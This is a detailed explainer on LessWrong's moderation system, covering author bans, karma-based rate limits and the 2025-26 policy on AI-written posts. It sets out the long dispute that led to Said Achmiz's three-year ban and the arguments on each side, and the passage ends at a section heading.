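# How Lightcone Infrastructure moderates LessWrong, and the disputes over it

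## Who runs LessWrong, and how can moderators and authors restrict commenters?

LessWrong is an online forum about human rationality and artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on both subjects, founded it in 2009 around the Sequences, a series of essays totaling more than half a million words that the moderators still treat as background reading. By the mid-2010s, many of the best-known authors had left for their own blogs or Facebook, and the site had very little activity. A new full-time team under Oliver Habryka rebuilt it on new software in 2017 and 2018 as LessWrong 2.0. The team later became Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which runs the forum today with Habryka as head administrator. Several other moderators go by usernames, including Raemon, who took charge of moderating new users, and Ruby.

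Users vote each other's posts and comments up or down, and the resulting score is called karma. A user's total karma determines how much their votes count. Holding down the vote button casts a strong vote, which can count several times as much as an ordinary one. A new post starts as a Personal post on its author's blog page, and moderators promote some to the Frontpage, the page most visitors see. Each user also has a shortform page for brief notes, outside anyone else's comment section.

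The moderators work from a premise in Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism*. He argued that good discussion attracts people to a forum, and then some poor commenters arrive. None of them does anything outrageous enough to make removal an easy call, so moderators who dislike censorship wait for an undeniable offence. Meanwhile the best members, who have other places to go, leave, and the forum dies. Yudkowsky also urged ordinary users to downvote more readily. The current system follows both parts of his advice. The team restricts people who have broken no written rule, and users' downvotes can trigger restrictions with no moderator involved.

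### Authors as moderators of their own posts

The relaunched site first gave authors some of this power in February 2018, when Habryka announced in *New moderation tools and moderation guidelines* that authors with 100 karma could moderate comments on their own Personal posts, and those with 2,000 karma could also moderate comments on their Frontpage posts. An author first picks one of three labels. "Easy Going" means deleting only obvious spam and trolling, "Norm Enforcing" means upholding particular rules, and "Reign of Terror" means deleting whatever the author finds annoying or counterproductive. The author can then delete single comments, delete a whole thread without a trace, or ban a user from one or all of the author's posts. A user banned this way can still comment elsewhere and write their own posts, including a reply to the author.

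A week later, Raemon (2018) set out the theory in *Meta-tations on Moderation*, calling it a "public archipelago", with many small islands of discussion on one public site, each with its own norms. Raemon argued that rationalists were then talking mostly in private or on Facebook. Newcomers had to network their way into the right circles to keep up, and nobody could build on newer concepts because they couldn't assume readers shared them. Raemon granted that authors' control over comments would discourage some critics, but thought people greatly underestimated how much a fully public comment section under every post discourages authors. Critics could still write response posts, and if the discussion would otherwise happen in private, author control might not reduce open criticism at all.

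Said Achmiz, a commenter whose conflict with the team ended in a ban in 2025, answered that the Facebook threads should not be copied because their intellectual rigour was low. The original tools allowed deletions and bans that left no public trace, and Achmiz had already asked for a public log of every moderation action. Habryka had not considered one but liked the idea, and the team built it. The log has not always been complete. A reader later noticed that old author-level bans were missing, and a moderator found that a redesign had dropped the buttons for loading older entries.

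Some users suspected a less principled motive. One pointed out under the 2018 announcement that the 2,000-karma threshold let Yudkowsky delete comments on promoted posts but excluded most other authors, and that Yudkowsky had made such powers a condition of taking part. Habryka confirmed that this was "definitely a big consideration". But Habryka also said that the plan to let authors moderate their own pages predated any talks with Yudkowsky, and that traceless deletion was also useful against spammers, one of whom had left over 100 comments on a single post.

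The more lasting objection is that an author deciding whether to ban a harsh critic is judging their own case, at the moment when bias is most likely. A moderator replied that a ban does not silence the critic, who can still write a top-level post. The objector answered that it silences the critic locally, because readers of the original post no longer see the criticism beside it, and that other potential critics notice the ban. Another moderator, Ben Pace, shared the worry about suppressed criticism, but said some commenters are so unpleasant that an author might stop writing to avoid them. He argued that petitioning a moderator each time is too much to ask of people. Someone then proposed an ignore button, which would hide a commenter only from the author. Pace thought this would be like a group conversation in which one person pretends not to hear another.

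### The influx of 2023

Author-level tools don't address a large influx of newcomers. In April 2023, Raemon announced stricter moderation in *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*. New users were arriving because of their interest in AI, without much attachment to the site's standards of argument, and the influx had accelerated sharply over a few months. ChatGPT had been released less than six months earlier, Yudkowsky had just published an article in *TIME* calling for a halt to AI development, and LessWrong's traffic had doubled in a year. The team expected more waves of new users.

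Two changes were to take effect within a day or so. Users would need a minimum karma, somewhere between 1 and 10, to vote, and new users' comments would stay hidden until a moderator approved them. Raemon compared the site to a university, which has room for undergraduates as well as professors but does not admit everyone. On this view, a first post is something like an admissions essay.

In *LW moderation: my current thoughts and questions* (2023), Ruby ranked contributions on a scale of quality, with spam at level 0. Until then the moderators had let through anything at level 2 or above, meaning contributions that were tolerably written or at least earnest, and had downvoted the weak ones. Ruby argued that the bar should rise with the number of newcomers, because a site can explain things to a few of them but has to turn more away when many arrive.

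Raemon also suggested, in the comments under the April announcement, that every user start with a default limit of one comment a day and one post a week. A first upvote would raise the allowance to about three comments a day, and 5 to 10 karma would remove the limit. Downvotes would lower the allowance, eventually to one comment a month. The proposal rested on a rough estimate that each comment takes up about a fifth of a karma point's worth of readers' attention. By that estimate, someone who writes a hundred comments and earns 10 karma has used 20 points' worth of attention and returned 10, even if nobody downvoted anything.

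One commenter proposed testing the rule on people who joined three or four years earlier and became good contributors, and dropping it if it would have blocked more than a handful of the comments they made. This is a fair test because the damage a limit does to promising newcomers is otherwise invisible, since they just leave.

### Automatic rate limits

In June 2023, Raemon introduced a system in *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong* that was milder for newcomers than the April proposal. The thresholds in the latest published list, dated 25 January 2025, depend mainly on a user's total karma and recent karma. Total karma covers everything the user has written. Recent karma covers only their last 20 posts and comments, however old they are, and excludes their votes for their own work. Most of the limits also require a minimum number of different downvoters, so that one reader cannot trigger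 them alone.

| Trigger | Different downvoters | Further condition | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total karma below 5 | none | | 3 comments a day, 2 posts a week |
| Total karma −1 or lower | none | | 1 comment a day, 1 post per two weeks |
| Recent karma 1 or lower | none | total karma under 2,000 | 3 comments a day |
| Recent karma −1 or lower | 3 | | 1 comment an hour |
| Recent karma −5 or lower | 4 | | 1 comment a day |
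| Recent karma −15 or lower | 4 | total karma 500 or less | 1 comment per three days |
| Last month's karma −30 or lower | 5 | total karma −1 or lower | 1 comment a week |
| Recent karma −15 or lower | 4 | | 1 post a week |
| Recent karma −30, −45 or −60 | 5 | total karma −1 or lower | 1 post per two, three or four weeks |

Separate limits apply to an author whose last post did badly. At −15 with four downvoters, the author can publish one post a week, and at −45 with five, one every three weeks. The published rules are not quite consistent. Raemon later added a note that the escalating limits now apply only to users with negative total karma, but the list includes that condition only for the harshest steps and describes the hourly limit as applying even to users with more than 2,000 karma.

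Suppose a user has 300 total karma. Seventeen of their last 20 comments scored +1 each, and the three newest, in a heated thread, scored −9 each, with five people downvoting. Their recent karma is 17 − 27 = −10, so the list as written limits them to one comment a day. Each new comment then pushes an old +1 out of the 20-comment window. If the new comments score +2 each, the sum rises by one each time. It passes −5 at the sixth comment, and by the twelfth, after about a week, the user is free of all limits. If the new comments score +1 each, the sum stays at −10 until the bad comments start to leave the window at the eighteenth comment, on the eighteenth day. If nobody votes on the new comments, the sum falls by one each time, and after five of them the user is limited to one comment every three days.

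Users had worked out much of this themselves. One rate-limited user posted ironic tips under the rate-limit post. The first was not to reply to people who make foolish comments on your post, since their strong downvotes can get you restricted. The second was that, once restricted, you should write things nobody will vote on, to push the downvoted comments out of the window. This works only when the comments leaving the window are the downvoted ones. Another user noted that 20 comments can span months, so a limit meant to cool a heated exchange also affects people who rarely comment. A third had waited seven days to post a complaint. A moderator replied that such a harsh limit after a single exchange seemed "quite bad" and promised to raise it with the other moderators.

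Raemon accepted part of the criticism, agreeing that the requirement of several downvoters works poorly because people who write a lot collect some downvoters even when most readers like their comments. They then already meet the minimum, so one strong downvote can trigger a limit. An earlier discussion, *Rate limiting as a mod tool*, contains a more extreme version of this worry, that a user could search profiles for people with low recent scores and strong-downvote them off the site. In defence, Raemon argued that somebody has to separate mediocre writing from writing that is controversial or hard to judge, and that karma does this tolerably. Raemon thought it acceptable to wrongly limit some users, but called it reasonable to hold that even one is too many. In *LW account restricted: OK for me but not sure about LessWrong*, a moderator told another restricted user that the limits were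 "very much an experiment" and agreed that allowing one contribution a day stifles conversation.

The team has said few users run into the automatic limits. It has not published a count, so outsiders cannot tell how many good commenters the limits have driven away. The EA Forum, a related site for the effective altruism movement, has since adopted the same limits.

### Limits by hand, and Habryka's defence of them

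Moderators can also set any limit they like on any user, as they did for Achmiz. In the spring of 2024 they tried this more systematically. A rule flagged users whose comments already had a negative score and had drawn about five downvotes from people with more than 1,000 karma. Habryka and another moderator reviewed each case and imposed a limit in about 60% of them. The other moderator conceded that the rule did not have an amazing track record so far.

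One affected user reviewed the list of limited accounts and wrote that more than a dozen seemed to be making an honest effort. The user had expected the team to be restricting people who doubted the dangers of AI, but found plenty who feared AI as much as the moderators do. This is evidence against the charge of political bias, and it is stronger because it comes from a complainant. The other grievances remained, which were that users got no warning, that the rules were made after the fact, and that moderators pointed to no particular comment to learn from. The user added that many of those limited never post the 20 further comments that would clear their record.

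Habryka's reply in April 2024 is the fullest defence of rate limits by anyone on the team. Habryka prefers them to bans because limited users can still complain and take part in discussion on their own posts. Users limited to one comment every three days should take this as a request to comment mainly on their own posts. Habryka pays little attention to whether someone is trying, and looks instead at their effect on the site's discussions. Moderators may remove even comments that do no active harm, since this raises the proportion of good ones. Habryka thinks long-standing users deserve an explanation and a chance to argue back, and admitted that the team had not sufficiently provided this in this round. New users deserve relatively little. After spending many hundreds of hours giving people individual feedback, Habryka had concluded that it rarely helps, except with teenagers and people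 still learning English. The team relies on something like case law rather than a code of offences because, in Habryka's view, people will go as close as they can to any clearly defined limit.

Limits set by hand, and most of the automatic ones based on recent karma, don't apply to comments on a user's own posts. But under Raemon's published rules, the limits for users with under 5 total karma, and those for users below zero, do cover such comments, so newcomers and others with the least standing cannot freely answer questions about what they wrote. The refusal to give credit for effort is also a change from a year earlier, when, by Ruby's description, earnestness was enough to get a contribution through.

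The two sides disagree about whether the complainant was warned. The moderators said they had held three separate conversations with the complainant over the preceding months, and quoted messages they had sent, including "the rate limit is your warning". In those messages the moderators described a general impression and the pattern of votes, but the complainant wanted examples.

### AI-written text and the list of rejected posts

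By 2025, language models were writing many of the submissions the team had to review. *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* (March 2025) barred first-time writers from using any AI text. Established users could have AI help if they spent at least a minute on every 50 words, vouched for the facts, and avoided the typical style of an AI assistant. In *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, the team conceded in 2026 that the last condition had made the policy a ban in practice, and that moderators had enforced it "very inconsistently" against existing users.

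The 2026 policy replaced it with labelling. Text that a model wrote or substantially revised must go into a marked block that names the model, or into a labelled collapsible section. Light editing by a model, research help and computer code need no label. Software scores each post for signs of AI writing outside the blocks and rejects those above a threshold. The team lowered that threshold and extended automatic rejection to established users. New users may use the blocks too, but a first post that is mostly AI text is unlikely to be accepted.

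The team said it made the rule because readers treat writing as testimony. If someone asks an author why they are so confident of a claim, it is a bad answer to say that they did not write the sentence and do not quite believe it. Neel Nanda, a researcher who studies the inner workings of AI models, objected that the rule lumps careful work together with junk. Nanda dictates a draft, has a model tidy it in a style learned from earlier posts, and edits the result, and had written several widely read posts with substantial AI help. Nanda asked why authors could not just declare that they stood by every word. A moderator answered that people, including high-karma users, judge this badly. The moderators then allowed Nanda's posts because tidying up dictation counts as light editing and the detector had scored them at zero. That result is sensible, but Nanda had read the written rule as covering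 those posts, and a less prominent author might not have asked.

One moderator, who worried more about what AI text would do to the site's culture, dissented in the other direction and wanted the blocks to look like quotations so that skimming readers could not mistake them for the author's own words. Several readers said they could not see where a block ended. The designers had deliberately kept the difference between the blocks and the surrounding text subtle.

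Ruby opened a public list of rejected posts and comments in 2023 and explained it in *Rejected Content Section*. Before that, moderators had to either approve poor first submissions, which everyone then had to scroll past, or block them out of sight, where nobody could catch a mistake. Now they can block submissions and still let anyone check their decisions. Most entries include a reason, often from a standard set: the post covers beginner-level AI material, doesn't address earlier discussion of its topic, takes too long to reach its point, or contains confused reasoning. Literal spam goes through a separate process. Someone who disagrees with a rejection can write to the team, raise it in the monthly open thread, or publish a post about it.

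The first readers of the list of rejected posts were mostly sympathetic. One said the posts hurt to read and left them with more respect for the moderators. The list's contents have changed since then. A new member who read it to learn the site's rules wrote in *A letter to the editor* that they were surprised by how many posts were rejected for suspected AI writing.

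## How did the conflict with Said Achmiz end in a ban?

Said Achmiz joined LessWrong in 2010 and had about 13,500 karma by 2023, so the limits for newcomers and low scorers did not apply to him. He is known for asking authors to define a term or give an example, and if the answer doesn't satisfy him, he says so and keeps asking. Zack M. Davis, a long-time LessWrong author and a friend of his, describes the benefits of this in *Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"* (2026). Davis once emailed Achmiz several rounds of explanation for a passage that had confused readers, and Achmiz kept pointing out where its central analogy failed. Davis liked the analogy but eventually cut it, and thought the passage was clearer without it, though less engaging.

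Achmiz also built readthesequences.com, which hosts Yudkowsky's essays, and GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong. Habryka wrote that this work had raised the team's threshold for banning Achmiz "very substantially". In 2023 Ben Pace said that nobody outside Lightcone and MIRI, Yudkowsky's research institute, had done more to keep the Sequences and LessWrong alive.

### The early warnings

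*Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* (Habryka, 2025) starts its chronology of the conflict in 2017, when a moderator named Elizabeth told Achmiz, with Habryka's agreement, that the team would ban him unless he changed his behavior. Achmiz answered in a private chat that taking so much care over tone would be more trouble than the site was worth to him. He saw no point in commenting if he couldn't say what he really thought about things like Double Crux, a technique in which two people who disagree look for the facts that would change their minds. The team replied that it would insist on the tact he had shown in that conversation, and that there would be no hard feelings if he left. He stayed, the team did not ban him, and in Habryka's view he did not change.

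Pace issued the next warning in 2018, in a thread of about 32,000 words under Achmiz's comments on a post. He argued that a forum needs people who produce ideas and people who test them, and that the relaunched site was still trying to get the first group to write. Low-effort criticism that felt aggressive, he argued, would drive those writers away before the team had built a better way to test ideas. A week later he made the warning official, saying the team would suspend Achmiz for a month if he again drew a writer into a long exchange by demanding a lot of explanation while putting in little effort himself.

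The third long argument ran over New Year's Eve 2019 and New Year's Day 2020 and reached about 35,000 words. Habryka wrote around 40 of the comments, arguing that Achmiz's style was corrosive. At about this time, Achmiz also wrote that authors always have an obligation to answer simple requests for clarification, and that readers should assume that an author who doesn't answer is ignorant. The moderators quoted this principle against him for years. Achmiz later explained that the author need not reply in person, since a link or someone else's answer would do if the author endorsed it.

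Habryka says that during this period the team asked Achmiz to stop implying that authors owed him answers, and that Achmiz refused. Achmiz replied that nobody had asked him to, and that the comment Habryka links to as evidence contains no request. In the part Achmiz quotes, a moderator only announces that the team will strongly downvote his low-effort comments "with no exceptions". Achmiz has a point about that comment, but Pace did tell him in an official warning what to stop doing and what would happen if he didn't. That warning was about uneven effort, though, and did not mention implied obligations. Habryka concedes in a footnote that it is "a bit unclear what exactly happened".

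The moderators also disagree about whether the warning worked. Habryka wrote in 2025 that nothing about Achmiz's behavior changed afterwards. Raymond Arnold, the moderator who posts as Raemon, wrote in 2023 that he didn't think there had been any problems for about three years, and called Achmiz "quite law-abiding/honorable" about the matter. Arnold's recollection is hard to reconcile with the New Year's thread, less than two years after the warning. But he was writing closer to the events than Habryka was, and he had little reason to flatter Achmiz in a post that restricted him.

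### The dispute with Duncan Sabien

Duncan Sabien, who wrote many of the site's highly ranked posts, published *Basics of Rationalist Discourse* in early 2023. It proposed norms for arguing well, and Achmiz criticized it in the comments. The two argued again under a response by Davis, and around then Sabien banned Achmiz from commenting on his posts. Arnold then announced stricter moderation in *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, and a user suggested *Basics* as the standard for the whole site. Achmiz objected that a post should not become the site's standard if some users in good standing can't discuss it.

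Sabien's next post on the subject, *Killing Socrates*, criticized a general pattern of commenting on LessWrong. He did not name Achmiz, but commenters did, and they debated whether Achmiz was good for the site in a comment section where he couldn't reply. The two men argued again under a post by another user, gjm, where Achmiz made claims about what Sabien had done. Sabien considered the claims so false that he called them intentional lies. Achmiz rejected the accusation.

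Arnold set out these events on 14 April 2023 in *Moderation notes re: recent Said/Duncan threads*, after the moderators had spent about two hours discussing the case. The post drew 560 comments, totaling about 64,000 words. Sabien wrote there that requests for examples were a core part of good discussion, but he objected to people who spend more than 85% of their time on the site asking others to do the work. He also wanted moderators to correct misrepresentations within about a day.

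Arnold found fault with both men. In *Preliminary Verdict (but not "operationalization" of verdict)* (2023), he wrote that they were probably among the five users who had drawn the most complaints since the relaunch, and possibly the top two. Both obeyed any concrete rule the moderators gave them, but each had a strong idea of what LessWrong should be. Arnold compared them to people trying hard to be good citizens of another country. The site's rules are meant for people who have an occasional bad day, and work poorly against someone pursuing a different vision of the site within the rules.

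Arnold thought it "sketchy" of Sabien to write what looked like a thinly veiled campaign against Achmiz in a place where Achmiz could not answer. He wanted a rule that posts trying to change the site's norms must be open to comments from everyone. But he also thought Sabien had noticed a real problem. If moderators act only on behavior that rates at least 3 out of 10 for badness, someone who often behaves at 2.5 or 2.9 can do a lot of harm without moderators acting, and anyone who complains about a single comment will seem to be overreacting. Arnold was less persuaded by the demand for quick corrections, because moderators had limited time and he had seen nobody but Sabien give the problem such a high priority.

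Arnold usually found Achmiz's first couple of comments on a post worthwhile, but thought the long exchanges that followed did damage. He gave several reasons for not simply banning him. Achmiz had done important work on the related sites, and most of his comments were "pretty reasonable and good". He was also unusually resistant to fashionable ideas, and Arnold wrote that such ideas sometimes really are empty. LessWrong was also less fragile than in 2018, when Arnold had feared that annoying commenters could kill it.

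The preliminary verdict allowed each man two more comments and then suspended him until he reached an agreement with the team. To reach one, he could commit to a significant change in behavior, accept a technical limit, or stop commenting on other people's posts. Sabien replied that he would be fine with most versions of any of the three. Davis condemned the restrictions on Achmiz "in the strongest possible terms".

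### The 2023 rate limit

Arnold then spent a week checking whether he could find real examples of the behavior he objected to, or had just formed a stereotype of Achmiz. His clearest example was an old thread about Circling, a group conversation practice, in which Achmiz asked for examples and then questioned each one in a way Arnold found frustrating. He could not recall others offhand, and he was not confident that Achmiz had done this much in recent years. For the quarrel with Sabien alone, he would have banned one or both of them for a week at most. But he gave great weight to Achmiz's old statement that authors are obliged to respond, because he thought authors felt pressure to respond whether or not Achmiz intended it.

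Arnold limited Achmiz to three comments per post per week. This would let Achmiz ask a question, get an answer and respond to it, but would end the exchange before it could escalate. It would also show that the team had no problem with the initial question. Achmiz could still write his own posts, and authors could let him comment freely on theirs. Arnold offered to lift the limit if Achmiz could show that he would stop implying that people had to engage with him, or if someone proposed a clearer rule that served the same purpose. Arnold said he was "not very confident" in the decision. The recent evidence was thin, and the limit makes more sense as a way to end a five-year argument than as a penalty for anything Achmiz had done that spring.

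Habryka had proposed offering Achmiz between $10,000 and $100,000 to change his style or comment less in certain contexts, so that the arrangement would feel more like a trade and less like a humiliation. He estimated that the decision had already taken about two and a half weeks of staff time, and said he would rather have given Achmiz the money. Other users were astonished, and one warned that such payments would reward people for being just annoying enough. The team imposed the limit instead, which at first blocked Achmiz from replying in the discussion of his own case. A moderator apologized for this.

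Sabien also received a moderator notice. Habryka described it at the time as a warning, partly for conduct that fell under the same standard, and in his later chronology he mentions a rate limit only for Achmiz. So the outcomes differed, although the preliminary verdict had treated the two men alike.

Achmiz's limit lasted three months, though some users took it to be permanent. Davis called it arbitrary persecution of a member with a long record of popular contributions. When the limit expired, Arnold said he had no plans to impose it again unless a new problem came up.

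### The author-level ban of 2025

Habryka has given two accounts of how long Achmiz's behavior improved after the limit. In the ban announcement, he wrote that Achmiz behaved better "for a few months". In a comment below it, he suggested that the improvement had lasted until a few months before the ban, which would be well over a year longer.

The final round began in the summer of 2025, when Gordon Worley argued in a post that people can practice some religions without giving up an honest search for truth. Achmiz replied that organized religion puts people under intense social pressure to believe very harmful false things, and he called one passage of the post "a perfect example of the damage done by religion". Worley thought the comment was too combative and banned Achmiz from commenting on his posts.

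Another user rewrote one of Achmiz's comments to try to show that he could have made the same points more politely. The new version was 166 characters shorter and, by that user's estimate, about half as rude. Davis objected that it also made a weaker claim. It no longer described the false beliefs as very harmful, and it said only that believers can slide into muddled thinking, where Achmiz had said that they "very quickly" do. Davis was right that the meaning had changed, but the new version was also less rude because it dropped some mocking phrases that added nothing to the argument.

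According to Habryka, Achmiz and others then called the author a coward on Achmiz's shortform page. Wei Dai, a veteran contributor, went back to the 2018 announcement of authors' moderation powers and argued in its comments that authors should not be able to ban users from their posts. The resulting thread was about 61,000 words long. The moderators answered that authors should be free to enforce different norms without other commenters reliably punishing them for it.

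Habryka treated the episode as a repeat offense. He said the team had limited Achmiz in 2023 for claiming that authors who used their moderation tools were acting in bad faith and deserved social punishment, and that Achmiz had now called for authors to face censure again. But the main reason Arnold gave in 2023 was the pressure on authors to reply. Achmiz also denies having called for censure. He says that he only argued for his views in the thread Habryka cites and never urged anyone to do anything, and he asks what censure he supposedly demanded and from whom. If Habryka's account of the shortform page is accurate, Achmiz did socially punish an author for using an author-level ban, by publicly insulting them. But Habryka's wording suggests that Achmiz urged others to penalize authors, which is a different act.

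### The site-wide ban

On 22 August 2025 Habryka banned Achmiz from LessWrong for three years. He argued that Achmiz's comments had for years pushed the site toward contemptuous, unproductive criticism, and that every milder measure had failed. When several readers assumed that the Sabien dispute had been decisive, Habryka replied in the comments under the announcement that it had not, and guessed that the ban would have come somewhat earlier without it. He considered Achmiz's conduct toward Sabien among the most understandable of his lapses, because Habryka himself had been drawn into aggressive conflicts with Sabien. Another moderator, who sits on Lightcone's board, told Achmiz that the team would probably have banned him several years sooner if that moderator had left at the start of LessWrong 2.0.

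Habryka gave Achmiz two weeks to answer questions and defend himself under a single comment below the announcement. Habryka also promised to add a statement of up to about 3,000 words to the post if Achmiz sent it within ten days. Habryka limited his own time in the comments to ten hours. He told Achmiz not to vote outside that thread.

Achmiz used the two weeks to challenge the history, starting with its first paragraph, where Habryka wrote of spending about a hundred hours almost every year trying to get him to "understand and learn" how to comment well. Achmiz said this treated a disagreement about how to run a forum as a lack of knowledge on his part. The moderator on Lightcone's board partly agreed and drafted a new version that described differences of "preference, principle, and experience". Habryka's figure is also hard to reconcile with Arnold's 2023 estimate that the whole team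 had spent between 100 and 200 hours on discussions with Achmiz, although Habryka may have been counting other work.

Achmiz also objected to the claim that authors end up hosting threads of more than a hundred comments about his behavior. He said the moderators start these threads and keep them going. Habryka's own chronology partly supports this, since the 2018 thread contained Pace's long warning and Habryka wrote about 40 comments in the New Year's thread. But the long 2025 thread started with Wei Dai, who is not a moderator.

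One user deactivated their account in protest, and others pleaded with them to stay. The ban was still in force when Davis published the rebuttal in May 2026, and it is due to end in August 2028.

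## What kind of criticism does Lightcone think harms the site, and what do critics answer?

In *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, Habryka bases his case for the ban on a view of how forums go bad. He describes two "attractors", cultures that communities tend to slide into and then stay in.

The sneer attractor is a culture of vague contempt. Its members never quite say what is wrong with the thing they mock, so each reader fills in their own complaint, and people who would disagree about the details appear to agree. When pressed for a reason, they retreat into irony. They aren't building anything together, so they never need to argue productively. Habryka's examples include SneerClub, a Reddit forum for mocking rationalists. He doesn't expect LessWrong to become that bad, but he fears a decline in which people post fewer new ideas, fewer readers come looking for them,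 and eventually only complaints remain.

In the LinkedIn attractor, members praise one another and keep disputes private, because each gains from a pact to protect everyone's reputation. Habryka gives the example of doctors who band together to block a trial that would show which of them are most effective. The pact harms people who need to know whom to trust, and they have no say in it. A community can be in both attractors at once, flattering its members and sneering at outsiders.

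Habryka concedes that Achmiz helped protect LessWrong from the LinkedIn attractor. Many users see Achmiz as standing for the principle that nobody owns their own reputation, and that hurt feelings don't entitle anyone to stop a critic from speaking. Habryka says he cares about this principle too, but he worries more about sneering and thinks Achmiz moved the site substantially toward it.

Davis answers in *Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"* that Habryka abandons the principle almost as soon as he states it, because he then justifies a ban partly by how dejected authors feel. Davis also thinks Achmiz's comments aren't sneering, because sneerers hide their objections, while Achmiz is willing to state his and answer questions about them at length. Habryka partly agrees, writing that even Achmiz's worst comments are better than SneerClub's and that Achmiz explains himself when asked. The charge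 of sneering therefore has to rest on Achmiz's tone and its effect on readers, and whether it holds depends on what happened in particular threads.

### Two quotations and "Hm."

One of Habryka's examples is a 2018 exchange under "Zetetic Explanation," a post by Benjamin Hoffman (Benquo). Hoffman complained that conventional teaching has no connection to how students ordinarily get through their lives, and that it doesn't resemble the skills people use in time-travel or Robinson Crusoe stories. Achmiz quoted the two passages and added only "Hm." Hoffman asked for his best guess at what they meant. Achmiz replied that he had assumed Hoffman meant what he wrote, which seemed contradictory rather than mysterious. He then explained that time-travel stories and Robinson Crusoe are fictional.

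Habryka sees the comment as the first step in a familiar pattern, in which Achmiz implies that an author has broken some social norm and deserves punishment. The author writes a long answer, and Achmiz dismisses it. When someone asks by what standard he is condemning the author, he says he is only discussing the subject. The author gives up, feels hated by much of the site, and probably doesn't post again.

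Davis reads the same comment as a substantive objection that stories about imaginary skills are a poor model for teaching real ones. The comment was terse but on topic, and Davis thinks arguing with someone does not punish them. Davis adds that Hoffman once sent an email quoting two of Davis's passages, followed only by a row of question marks. Davis thanked him and explained the apparent contradiction. That email was private, though, and Habryka's worry is largely about what an author thinks the audience believes.

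When the 2018 argument moved on to yeast, Hoffman claimed that his explanation of it would let a reader make hard cider from apples. Achmiz cited cider-making instructions which warned that naive methods give poor results. Habryka treats this as more insinuation. Davis objects that Habryka never asks whether Achmiz was right. The complaint is fair, because a critic who finds an answer inadequate may be correct. Habryka also wrote, wrongly, that as far as he could tell Achmiz did little intellectual work in the rest of the thread. Achmiz replied that he had written more than a dozen further comments there, totaling almost 6,000 words, and Davis found that Habryka had called one of them "a great comment" at the time.

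In the discussion under *Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"*, a commenter named Jimmy, who took no position on the ban, went through the opening exchange line by line and found contempt in it. In his reading, Achmiz left no room for having misread Hoffman when he said he had assumed Hoffman meant what he wrote, and he didn't seem surprised that Hoffman would make such an obvious mistake. Jimmy would have asked whether the argument fails once you notice that the stories are fiction, and then added, "What am I missing?" That wording makes the same objection without suggesting that Hoffman doesn't belong on the site.

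Jimmy thinks the site's norms make this kind of contempt impossible to answer. Because Achmiz can't openly say that an error is so basic that its author should leave, the author can't openly dispute it, and the resentment grows. This reading is more convincing than Habryka's or Davis's because it allows the comment to be both a valid objection and an insult. But it doesn't imply that Achmiz should be banned. Jimmy wants people to learn to have such arguments openly. Hoffman called Achmiz annoying and insulting, but he later condemned the explanation of the ban for appealing to bad principles.

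Another commenter thought the two sides were talking about different kinds of correction. Pointing out that a mathematician started a sum at 0 instead of 1 is useful even if the proof still works. But if someone says they need to fill their car with gas, objecting that the gas goes in the tank and not on the seats is useless, because listeners have to do some of the work of understanding, as the philosopher Paul Grice argued. On this account, Achmiz's critics accuse him of the second kind of correction, while his defenders think the critics are complaining about the first. The commenter counted "Hm." as the second kind. Davis replied that authors have an incentive to pass off real errors as pedantry.

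### Is it too easy to ask questions?

Habryka guesses that answering a critical comment well takes about five times as long as writing one. At that ratio, a critic who spends an hour a day on questions can create five hours of work for authors. The critic also risks little, because he can take credit for drawing out a good answer or exposing a bad idea. Nobody minds if the critic stops replying, but the author usually feels bound to continue. Habryka sees no problem with this among people who trust each other. He compares the same exchange with a hostile critic to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone shuts down a website by flooding it with requests.

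Mathematicians also ask each other pointed questions, and Habryka considers this healthy. But people in a seminar can hear the questioner's tone, and they remember who keeps taking up time with questions that have easy answers. A forum whose readers keep changing mostly lacks these checks. Achmiz replied that the comparison fails unless his own questions had easy answers. He invited readers to look up his requests for examples and count how often anyone readily supplied some. He gave no count himself, and a low one could mean either that many authors had nothing to support their claims or that good examples take a long time to write up, which is Habryka's complaint.

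Davis agrees that asking is easier than answering but sees nothing wrong with that. An honest author benefits when a question exposes a flaw, and readers can vote down questions that aren't worth answering. Thorough answers also tend to earn more karma than questions do, which rewards the extra work.

Habryka thinks voting fails in these threads. In his view, Achmiz's first comment usually gets upvotes because readers rarely downvote a question. About three levels down, almost the only people still voting are the moderators and a few very active users with a strong interest in Achmiz's comments. Unless the moderators step in, the author sees reply after reply voted down and may take this for the opinion of the whole site. If Habryka is right, downvoting doesn't help authors where they most need it. But he says he doesn't look at vote data and isn't confident about this. The team could test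 the theory by counting the voters at each level of these threads, without identifying anyone.

One commenter suggested that critics should say at the outset what they doubt. The commenter had argued on and off for perhaps two years with other researchers at MIRI before realizing that they disagreed about how to approach the whole problem, and thought that fewer conversations would have been derailed if they had said so sooner. Davis answered that critics may not know how deep their disagreement goes until they hear the author's reply.

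### Does an author have to answer?

Habryka argues that authors can't simply ignore Achmiz, and cites Achmiz's 2020 statement that they are obliged to answer. Moderators and authors rejected that principle at the time, but most people never read the thread, and Habryka thinks each new question from Achmiz still implies the obligation.

On the day he made the 2020 statement, Achmiz explained that someone else could answer. In 2023 he went further and wrote that people should downvote and ignore any comment they think is bad, including his. Davis says the ban announcement misrepresents Achmiz's view by quoting the 2020 statement without these explanations. Habryka did link to the first explanation in a footnote.

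Achmiz concedes less in his clarifications than he seems to. According to Davis, Achmiz considers simple requests for definitions and examples productive, so his permission to ignore bad comments doesn't obviously extend to the questions that authors complain about. He also still holds that readers will rightly think less of an author who habitually leaves good questions unanswered. Habryka overstates the duty to reply, but he is right that Achmiz thinks an author's silence should lower readers' opinion of them.

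Davis defends this as a matter of probability. Authors who can't answer a question are more likely to stay silent, so silence is evidence that they can't, and a norm against drawing that conclusion would require readers to believe something false. This is true, but the evidence can be weak. Suppose 30% of authors can't answer a question and 90% of those stay silent, but 60% of authors who can answer also stay silent because they are busy. Then 27% of all authors are silent because they have no answer, and 42% are silent although they have one. Seeing silence should raise a reader's estimate of the chance that the author can't answer from 30% to about 39%. That is far too low to justify assuming ignorance, which Achmiz recommended in 2020.

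### Punishing what is hard to catch

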